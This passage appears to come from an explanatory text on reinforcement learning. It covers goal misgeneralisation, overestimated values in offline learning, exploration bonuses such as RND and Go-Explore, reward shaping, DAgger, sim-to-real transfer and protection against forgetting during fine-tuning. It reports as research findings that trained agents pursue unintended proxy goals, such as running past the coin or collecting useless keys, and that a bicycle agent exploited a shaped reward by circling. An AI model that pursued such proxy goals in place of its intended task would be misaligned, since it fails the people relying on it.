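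Moving the coin in a small share of training levels can make a large difference. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The higher this share was, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level in the test. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in this game. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

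Other tasks may need more levels where the intended goal and the wrong one require different behavior. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those. The agent loses only 0.5% of the available reward, so training may stop before it corrects the mistake. More generally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if the share of such levels is no larger than the loss of reward that training tolerates.

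In tests on three small maze games, with ordinary training on randomly generated levels, goal misgeneralisation persisted in two of the games until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

### Mazes, keys and monsters

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one version, the agent had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Not every such agent ignores the cheese completely. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The network often went to the corner, but the paper concludes that it pursued more than one goal.

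In another maze, the target was a yellow gem in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on position. When tested with a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went to the star. Its training gave no reason to prefer colour or shape, but it had learned to follow colour, which would be a mistake if its owner wanted gems.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

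An agent can also create an untested situation by succeeding. Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. The agent could also pick up shields, each of which would destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did much better because it had already experienced the game without monsters.

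### Overestimated values for untested actions

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Suppose it has ten untested actions, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5.

This can lead the agent away from a good action it knows well. Suppose one of the ten actions has a true value of 1, and the agent has tried it often enough to estimate that value correctly. The other nine are untested and have a true value of 0. There is about a 79% chance that the agent estimates at least one of them above 1 and so passes over the best action.

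An agent that can act will discover the mistake by trying the action, as the greedy agent in the two corridors did. In this example, only one or two of the nine untested actions have an estimate above 1 on average, so the agent should soon return to the good one. (Testing can still be costly if the untested action is to drive off a cliff.)

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its choices. If the data don't show what happens after an overestimated action, more training on them won't correct the estimate. The error can also spread, because each value update uses the highest estimate in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overestimate of 1.5 there raises the target for the previous action by about 1.4. If every step adds new errors of the same size, the overestimate can build up to about 14.

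*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate and push the policy towards actions outside the data. An agent that learned by acting but no longer updates its policy faces the same risk, since it can't learn from its mistakes either.

### Lowering the value of untested actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method that penalises high estimates for untested actions. In its common form, training minimises this quantity:

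loss = prediction error on the data + c × (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of recorded actions)

The recorded actions are the ones in the dataset. The sampled actions come from a broader range, which often includes random actions and the current policy's choices (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The number c sets the penalty's strength and is often between 1 and 10.

Minimising the loss lowers the estimates for sampled actions and raises those for recorded ones. The prediction error also keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to what the data support. Estimates for untested actions fall the most because there are no data to counteract the lowering. The 2020 paper shows that the method can keep a policy's estimated value below its true value.

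In the example with ten actions, suppose the penalty lowers each of the nine untested estimates by 2 and leaves the tested one unchanged. The chance that any untested action looks better than the good action then falls from 79% to about 1%.

The method can also be too cautious. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, warns that the method's value estimates tend to be too low. If an untested action is the best one, the penalty makes the agent less likely to choose it, and the agent can't discover the mistake from a fixed dataset.

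The penalty applies to actions in states that the dataset contains. It could discourage the robot in the yard from turning onto an unfamiliar left-hand road, but it wouldn't teach the robot how to steer through a left bend if it ended up in one anyway.

### When varied training is enough

Agents often handle new situations well if their training was varied. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* with Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels.

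Agents trained on only a few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved scores on the training levels. Larger networks also generalised better.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels that restarted from the beginning after each failure. The agents became good at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers switched to random sequences, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

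These results are from 2019, and the number of levels needed will depend on the game, the network and the algorithm. More levels don't help, however, with a feature that is the same in all of them. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap. The agent could find its way through new layouts, but it ran past the coin when the coin was moved, because the coin's position had never changed in training.

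Robots benefit from broad training, as Green and colleagues' racing drones did. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls household robots and tests it only in places absent from its training data. These included mock homes for controlled comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic test.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), which aims to test vision-language-action models more realistically, calls π0.5's performance promising in tasks such as making beds, cleaning and sorting objects. π0.5 was trained on several kinds of robot data and material from the web. The test homes were new to the model, but it had already learned from data about many other places and objects.

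## How can training be made to reach the missing situations?

The robot in the yard could learn left bends if enough of them appeared in its training data, but it gets no extra reward for seeking them out. Its owner can add such a reward, start the robot in the missing situations, or bring in data from another source.

### A reward for unfamiliar states

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has seldom visited. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form based on counting:

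total reward = r + β/√N(s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward, N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the state it has just reached, and β scales the bonus. With β at 0.1, the first visit to a state adds 0.1 to the reward, the hundredth adds 0.01 and the ten-thousandth adds 0.001.

In the corridor with ten forks, the agent used to earn 0 for a run that ended at the fourth fork, and it learned nothing from that run. With the bonus, the agent earns something for every fork it reaches, and most for the forks it has rarely reached before, so failed runs now produce useful updates.

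In the yard, the bonus for a left turn has to outweigh the reward for a right turn. Suppose the two roads at a fork take equally long and the robot has already taken the right-hand one 10,000 times. If β is 0.5, the robot would get 0.5 for its first left bend and 1.005 for the right-hand road, so a robot that compares the two still goes right. If β is 5, the left-hand road gives more until the robot has taken it about 22 times. The robot will never take it more than about 25 times (in general, about β² times), because by then the bonus has shrunk to 1, the reward for a right turn. If 25 left bends are too few to learn from, the owner needs a larger β. Even if they are enough, the robot then goes back to right bends and may forget what it learned.

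The bonus also rewards the robot for reaching any unfamiliar state, including a patch of grass beside a left bend. Good driving increases the bonus only indirectly, when it takes the robot to more unfamiliar road.

Researchers usually choose β by hand. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its value can strongly affect learning, and the best value may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a bonus can bias the agent towards a worse policy, because the agent is maximising something other than the task reward. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, try to avoid this by using several bonuses only to construct a more informative update, while still optimising the policy for the task reward.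 They report better results than earlier methods in discrete and continuous environments.

Counting works poorly when the agent sees images, because almost every image is new. Kayal and colleagues compared four kinds of bonus in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent explored best with counting when it received a simple description of the grid. Counting did much worse with images, even though the program grouped them by a short code and counted the codes. A bonus for keeping the choice of actions random lost less performance with images, but it wasn't always the best bonus.

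### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. Their method, RND, uses two extra neural networks:

1. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations and tries to produce the same numbers as the target.
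3. The bonus for an observation is the predictor's squared error.

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor can match them only on observations like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent is somewhere new.

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, make several jumps, avoid an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a DQN with occasional random actions scored 0 after 200 million frames. Burda and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 2,497 points without a bonus and 8,152 with RND, compared with 4,753 for an average human. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

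RND's gains varied between games. It raised the average score in *Venture* from 0 to 1,859 but made little difference in *Solaris*, and neither agent found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

Earlier bonuses often rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. An agent in front of a television showing random static can never predict the next picture, so it can collect the bonus forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. RND avoids this problem because its target always gives the same output for the same observation. When Burda and colleagues changed RND to predict the next observation's features, the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, and the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether the next step would take it through the door.

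*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for learning progress instead of prediction error. Static then earns little reward because the agent's predictions of it don't improve. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent kept reaching new states while its bonus gradually declined.

RND did less well at plans that span a whole level. The first level has four keys and six doors, and its final room is behind two locked doors. To save keys for these, the player must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small, so the agent saved them only rarely and by accident.

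### When the novelty signal forgets

A novelty bonus should fall as the agent revisits a state. But the predictor in random network distillation (RND) is a neural network, so training it on new observations can undo what it learned about old ones. The agent then gets a bonus again for places it has already explored.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) saw this in the Atari game *James Bond*, in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*. Every episode begins with the same picture, yet RND's bonus for that picture rose during training. The player can't go back, so as the agent survived longer, the predictor trained on more later scenes before the opening picture appeared again.

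They tested this explanation in a 10 by 10 grid, where an agent moved at random and could not return to its starting square within an episode. The prediction error for the starting square fell when every episode lasted 200 steps, but rose when the episodes gradually grew longer.

To measure how much forgetting could harm exploration, Hwang and colleagues went back to visit counts, where they could set the rate of forgetting. In a MiniGrid task with six rooms, an agent with ordinary counts reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When every count shrank by 0.1% at each training iteration, the reward stayed close to 0. At that rate, a count with no new visits loses about 63% of its value in 1,000 iterations. The experiment shows that forgetting can ruin exploration, but the forgetting was artificial, so the result doesn't show how much RND loses in an ordinary game.

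One remedy divides the work among several predictors. When the prediction error suddenly jumps, the program stores the current predictor and starts a new one. It reuses the stored one when the agent sees a similar scene. This method improved on random network distillation (RND) in Atari games with varied scenery.

In *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*, Lee and Kim (2019) had already noticed the problem and given the predictor its own replay buffer. In an empty grid, the prediction errors for explored areas then stayed low. A score for how widely and evenly the agent explored rose from 43.2 to 46.7, a modest gain, with a reported spread of more than 2 on each figure. *Never Forget* (2019) found that in the shooting game *ViZDoom*, an agent with another prediction-based bonus also came to treat familiar states as new.

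Interference can also cause the opposite error. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND's bonus disappears over time as the predictor generalises. If practice on right bends also improves the predictor's output for left bends, left bends will look familiar before the robot has driven any. Some tasks allow a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on a network's errors. For example, *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) uses code coverage, which records which parts of a program have run.

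### Losing track of promising places

An exploration bonus based on a perfect count of visits can still leave places unexplored. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that starts each run between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and finds plenty of bonus there. By the time it has finished the east maze, it has probably forgotten how to cross the half of the west maze it explored. It has also used up the bonus along that route, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored half.

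They call this detachment. It involves both failures, because the agent forgets a route it knew and so never learns what lies beyond it.

A related problem, which they call derailment, comes from the random actions agents take to explore. Suppose a promising room lies 100 precise moves away, and 5% of the agent's moves are random. If any random move spoils the route, the agent reaches the room in only 0.6% of attempts.

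Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places and separating the return journey from exploration. To keep the archive small, the program shrinks each picture to 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey, and treats moments that then look alike as one place, or cell. It repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that seem promising, such as those it has seldom visited.
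2. It goes back to that cell by loading a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions, 100 at a time in the Atari games.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and updates an old cell if it has found a better route there.

This produces successful sequences of actions but no policy, and a fixed sequence may fail if the game varies slightly. A second stage therefore trains a policy on the best sequences, with random variation in the game.

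In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report an average score of 43,791 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same rules. When they defined the cells by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by shrunken pictures of the screen, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. The arm earned a reward only if it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a counting bonus. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials. The counting agent and Go-Explore used the same cells to judge what was new, so the difference between their results must come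 from how they used those cells.

The method also works without loading saved states. In another version, a policy learned to return to the chosen cell by playing the game normally. It averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* when cells were based on room and position.

### Starting runs closer to the goal

A program that can place an agent in any state can also make a sparse reward easier to reach by choosing where the agent starts. Go-Explore's second stage does this with the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018. Training starts near the end of a successful run. Once the agent can finish from there, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the agent can complete the whole run.

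In the corridor with ten forks, an agent that starts at the last fork succeeds half the time. Once it has mastered that fork, it starts one fork earlier and again has only one unfamiliar choice to make. It needs about 20 runs in total to get a first success at every stage, plus practice at each one. An agent that always starts at the entrance needs 1,024 runs on average for its first success. However, starting near the goal requires somebody to already have a successful run, or at least know which states lie near the goal.

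The yard needs less preparation, because its owner could carry the robot to a left bend for some of its runs, as long as a right turn lies beyond the bend.

### Newer searches for sparse rewards

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines saved states with RND's measure of novelty. Its program, GowU, runs groups of game copies in parallel with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. If several copies tie, it restarts from the least familiar of their states. GowU trains a policy only after this search ends, using the backward algorithm.

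The table compares its average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* with the results of Burda and colleagues and Ecoffet and colleagues.

| Method | Loads saved game states in training | Uses room and position to explore | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 2,497 |
| PPO with RND | No | No | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | No | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, returning by policy | No | Yes | 97,728 |
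| GowU | Yes | No | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 |

The methods also used different amounts of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, information about which differences between states matter helped Go-Explore more than anything else in the comparison.

Mhammedi and Cohan also trained a simulated hand with 24 controllable movements to hammer a nail, open a door and move a ball. The final policies used only camera images, were rewarded only for completing the task, and succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests. The search that came before them had extra help from a reward when the hand first touched the right object and a rule that counted losing contact as a failure. Turning the search's discoveries into policies took far more computing than the search itself.

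*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a term to Go-Explore that looks for holes in the explored area. If the archived cells surround a region that the agent has never entered, the program explores more often from the cells bordering it and gives up on those that repeatedly fail to lead inside. A robot that circles a block by turning right would surround the roads inside the block in this way.

TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. In worlds where both succeeded, it took a median of 126,000 steps, against 186,000 for Go-Explore. It didn't raise the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where such holes are rare.

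Carlson also used the method to collect training data for a navigation model in simulated homes. In unfamiliar homes, the resulting model succeeded 58% more often than one trained on perfect shortest-path demonstrations. This may be because perfect demonstrations, like those of Pomerleau's careful driver, leave out wrong turns and recoveries.

### Novelty search in deceptive mazes

A reward that measures progress can keep an agent away from the right route. Ecoffet and colleagues call such a reward deceptive and give the example of a household robot that gets more reward as it approaches a coffee machine. If the straight line to the machine ends in a dead end, the reward will lead the robot into it, and the robot can't get out without moving away from the machine and getting less reward.

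Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried ignoring progress toward the goal. They used evolution rather than reinforcement learning. A population of small neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze, and the program made varied copies of the best ones. One version of the search judged a robot by how close it finished to the goal. The other, novelty search, judged it by how far it finished from where other robots had finished, including an archive of earlier ones.

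The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 attempts, the search by distance in 3, and random selection of robots in 4. In novelty search, once robots had finished in the dead ends, finishing there again earned no reward, so the search moved on to longer routes.

The method depends on a good description of behaviour. Describing robots by their final positions worked in the maze because the maze was closed and the goal was itself a position. In an open field, robots could keep finishing somewhere new by driving further out. Final positions would also describe behaviour poorly in the yard, where two robots can end up in the same place after driving very differently.

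### Learning from a goal reached by accident

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced a way to learn from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. The policy receives a goal along with the state, so the same network can learn to reach many different places.

Suppose the robot is told to reach the gate but ends up at the shed. Under the original goal, the run earns nothing. The algorithm stores the run in the replay buffer as usual, then stores a second copy with "reach the shed" as the goal. In that copy the run succeeds, and its actions are a correct example of how to get to the shed.

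The simplest experiment used a row of switches. The agent could flip one switch at a time and earned a reward only when the whole row matched a target pattern. An ordinary DQN could solve the task with up to 13 switches, while a DQN with hindsight experience replay could solve it with 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

Relabelling goals works when an agent can reach many goals and skill at one carries over to others. It needs an algorithm that can learn from a replay buffer and a rule for deciding which goal a run has achieved. It can't create goals from places the robot never went, so if every run stays on right-hand roads, every relabelled goal will lie on them too.

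An agent can choose practice goals that lead it to more situations. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* sets sub-goals based on the agent's learning progress and reports more efficient exploration in discrete tasks with sparse rewards.

### Reward shaping

Designers often add smaller rewards along the way to the main one. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

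Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it reaches, and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains potential when it rides towards the goal and, apart from discounting, loses the same amount when it rides away.

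Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The result depends only on where the run began, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best. This requires that the potential depends only on the state and is 0 when a run ends, and that γ is the same as in the agent's own total. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward based on the state, action and next state will change the best policy in some environment.

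In the corridor, the potential could be 0.1 for each fork the agent has passed. With no discounting, a correct choice at the fourth fork then immediately adds 0.1 to the reward, and a wrong one, which ends the run, subtracts 0.3. A value function can learn from this difference after one step. An algorithm that learns only from each run's total reward benefits much less, because the extra rewards cancel when they are summed.

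The guarantee also has a drawback, because if the best policy avoids left bends, it will still avoid them after this kind of shaping. To make left bends part of the best policy, the owner of the yard has to change the objective, for example by adding a reward of 1 for a clean left turn. That is the most direct fix for a narrow reward, but the owner has to know which skills are missing.

### An expert who labels the learner's own states

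A robot that copies an expert can also end up in situations its training didn't cover. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step in situations the expert covered, and a drive lasts 1,000 steps. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes per drive. But if its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, it may keep steering wrongly for the rest of the drive, and the average could rise to about 50 mistakes per drive.

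DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", fills this gap. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It works in rounds:

1. The robot trains on the expert's own driving.
2. The robot drives, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
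4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, and the robot trains again on the whole collection.

Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but he had to guess which mistakes the van would make. DAgger reveals the learner's actual mistakes by running it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game. The learner was a simple controller that steered by a weighted sum of image features. When it trained only on the expert's driving, it kept falling off the track, and more of the same data didn't help. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

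DAgger takes up the expert's time, and labelling can be hard for a person who isn't in control and can't feel how the vehicle responds. The learner also has to visit bad states before anyone can label them. If the learner never chooses a left-hand road, DAgger will produce no labels for left bends.

### Exploration on physical machines

Most of these results come from simulated worlds, where a crash does no damage. Most experiments by Burda and colleagues used 1.97 billion frames each, more than a year of continuous play at the game's normal speed. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that returning a physical system to an arbitrary earlier state is often impractical, so the most efficient versions of Go-Explore and GowU often can't be used on a real robot.

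Bonuses can also attract an agent to danger. Once RND agents had collected the rewards they knew how to get, they often stayed near hazards, for example jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Lee and Kim trained a simulated combat aircraft for 60,000 episodes. It flew at random at first, then was repeatedly shot down as it ventured further, before it learned to avoid missiles.

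Penalties for damage make exploration safer but can stop it altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues consider a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses reward when it damages itself. Early on, it is much more likely to get damaged than to find anyone, so it may learn to stay where it is. A human can prevent the damage by blocking dangerous moves, as in the *Pong* experiment of Saunders and colleagues, but the robot then gets no practice at recovering from those moves.

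Many researchers therefore train in simulation and move the finished policy to a real machine. A simulator never matches reality exactly, so they vary its settings at random, hoping the real world will fall within the range the policy was trained on. This method is called domain randomisation, and the random colours that helped the DeepRacer car are one example. Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied physical properties such as mass and friction while a simulated arm learned to push an object to a target. The policy performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation, without any training on the real arm.

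As with the DeepRacer cars, variety in training helps only if it covers the differences the machine will encounter, and wide variation requires a lot of training. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) made the simulator more varied each time the policy performed well across the current range. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the real hand then completed the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts.

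## How can an agent keep skills it is not practising?

A robot that can steer round left bends may lose the skill while it practises right ones, because the same updates that improve one skill can damage the other. Switching learning off would prevent the damage but would also stop the robot improving. Researchers try to protect old skills during training, either by penalising changes to them or by mixing in old examples.

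In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) compared four ways to keep skills an agent is not practising. Their agents began with useful skills from earlier training and then learned a larger task by reinforcement learning. The agents often lost the old skills, which should have given them a head start, before reaching the part of the task that required those skills.

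### Skills that an agent needs only later

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a task into two sets, CLOSE and FAR. The agent can easily reach CLOSE states from the start, so it visits them often. It can reach FAR states only through CLOSE ones, so it rarely sees them until it has learned to get that far. In a video game, the first level might be CLOSE and the later levels FAR. As the agent practises the first level, interference can ruin its play on later ones.

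One common way for an agent to forget a skill is through a state coverage gap, where its earlier training covered the later part of a task (FAR) but not the part it meets first (CLOSE). For example, a robot arm that could already pick up and place objects was given a task in which it had to open a drawer first. It forgot how to handle the objects before it had learned to open the drawer.

In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has learned by copying an expert but makes small errors. It behaves fairly well everywhere, but its errors add up early in the task, so it seldom reaches FAR. As fine-tuning corrects its behaviour in CLOSE, its behaviour in FAR gets worse.

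In both cases, the agent has to master FAR to do well, so the reward gives it an incentive to relearn what it lost. The robot in the yard has no such incentive because it can earn its full reward without left bends.

### An example with two states

The paper's smallest example has one CLOSE state and one FAR state, and a single number, θ, determines the policy in both. In CLOSE, the agent moves to FAR with probability θ and otherwise stays in CLOSE. In FAR, it stays with probability f, which depends on θ, and otherwise returns to CLOSE.

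Moving to FAR or staying there earns 1. Staying in CLOSE earns r₀, and going back to CLOSE earns r₁. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and the value of starting in CLOSE is:

v = 10 × [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − 0.9f) + 0.9θr₁(1 − f)] / (1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ)

For the state coverage gap, r₀ is 0, r₁ is −1 and f is 2|θ − 0.5|. The agent trained only in FAR, which left θ at 0. It always stays in FAR if it starts there, but it never leaves CLOSE. Fine-tuning starts it in CLOSE and changes θ in small steps that increase the value.

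| θ | Chance of leaving CLOSE | Chance of staying in FAR | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.11 | 11% | 78% | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 |

Learning stops at θ = 0.11 because a small step in either direction lowers the value. The agent has become slightly better at leaving CLOSE and much worse at staying in FAR. If f had stayed at 1, the value would have kept rising with θ until it reached 10, so protecting the old skill would also have let the agent learn the new one.

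For the imperfect cloning gap, r₀ is 0.99 and r₁ is 0. As θ rises from 0 to 0.975, f falls slowly from 1 to 0.95, then climbs back to 1 when θ is 1. (The paper's text swaps the formulas for f in the two examples, but its graph captions match the reported values.) A perfect copy of the expert has a θ of 1 and earns 10. A copy that is off by 0.05 earns about 9.58, and small improvements then lead it away from the expert, to a θ of 0.08 and a value of 9.93. The agent ends up earning only slightly less than the expert, and once in FAR it would still stay 99.6% of the time, but it has mostly stopped going to FAR.

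Another small example shows that forgetting depends on how the agent stores a skill. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home, and its input has opposite signs on the two trips. It has already learned the return trip. If it learned this mainly as a constant tendency to go left, practising the outward trip removes that tendency and ruins the return. The practice interferes much less if the agent learned to respond to the input. Forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then reached it less often early in training.

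### Four methods of protection

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skill:

penalty = λ × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value before fine-tuning, wᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance, which is how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the old policy's choices.

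Suppose the two-weight robot starts with weights of 2 and −2, and the program calculates their importance from left bends, where the features are (0.5, 1). The first weight is then a quarter as important as the second, so training mostly changes the first. When the right-bend output reaches +3, the weights are about 3.88 and −1.76, and the left-bend output is +0.18, compared with +0.6 without EWC. EWC has reduced the damage, but the robot still steers the wrong way on left bends because the output is positive.

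Weights of about 4.67 and −3.33 would handle both bends, because the two changes cancel out in a left bend. EWC penalises the change in each weight separately, so it penalises changes that cancel out as much as changes that add up. A stronger penalty could keep the left-bend output negative, but only by holding the right-bend output below about +2.7.

Behavioural cloning usually means imitating an expert, but an agent can also use it to rehearse its own old policy. Before fine-tuning, the program stores some states from the earlier training, along with the probabilities that the old policy gave to each action there. During fine-tuning, it penalises the new policy for giving different probabilities in those states. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

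KL = Σ old(a|s) × log[old(a|s) / new(a|s)]

The sum runs over all actions. Suppose the old policy steered left in a left bend 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. The KL divergence is 0 if the new policy does the same, 0.37 if it steers left only half the time, and 1.76 if it steers left 10% of the time. The program averages the divergence over the stored states.

Kickstarting uses the same penalty but averages it over the states that the current policy visits. It needs a copy of the old network but no old data.

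Episodic memory keeps old experience in a part of the replay buffer where new experience can't replace it. In the robot experiments, it took up 10,000 of the buffer's 100,000 slots. Pomerleau's balanced buffer had a similar purpose, but it let new pictures gradually replace old ones. Episodic memory suits algorithms that already learn from a replay buffer, but on-policy algorithms such as PPO can become unstable when they train on old data.

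### More than 10,000 points in NetHack

NetHack is a complex game about exploring a dungeon that changes with every run. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a neural network that had learned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. The network scored just over 5,000 points, the best result for a neural network at the time. But it rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend went much deeper. This difference between the network and the program it learned from is an example of an imperfect cloning gap.

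The table compares the starting network with agents that then trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting network, with no further training | 5,218 |
| Trained from random weights | 776 |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 647 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Fine-tuning without protection against forgetting removed almost 90% of the starting score, leaving the agent no better than one trained from random weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented some of the loss, but only behavioural cloning and kickstarting improved on the starting network.

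The researchers also tested the agents on level 4, using 200 saved games in which AutoAscend had just arrived there. Kickstarting and behavioural cloning consistently did better on this level than unprotected fine-tuning, while EWC helped only for a time.

The comparison is limited to one kind of character, the human monk, and scores varied widely between games. With kickstarting, some games ended with as many as 50,000 points and many others with about 1,000. The researchers also switched off a bonus for random actions when they used a protection method, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference in score.

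### Room 7 and the robot arm

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. This produced a state coverage gap. At intervals they placed the agent in Room 7 and measured how often it collected something there or left by a different exit.

Without protection against forgetting, the agent's success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the rate stayed close to that level throughout.

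Behavioural cloning also led to faster learning and a higher final score in the whole game. EWC sped up learning compared with unprotected fine-tuning, but its score levelled off lower. So an agent can keep an old skill and still do worse overall, because the protection also limits what it can learn in the new rooms. In a repeat of the test with other rooms, however, behavioural cloning failed to prevent the loss in Room 14.

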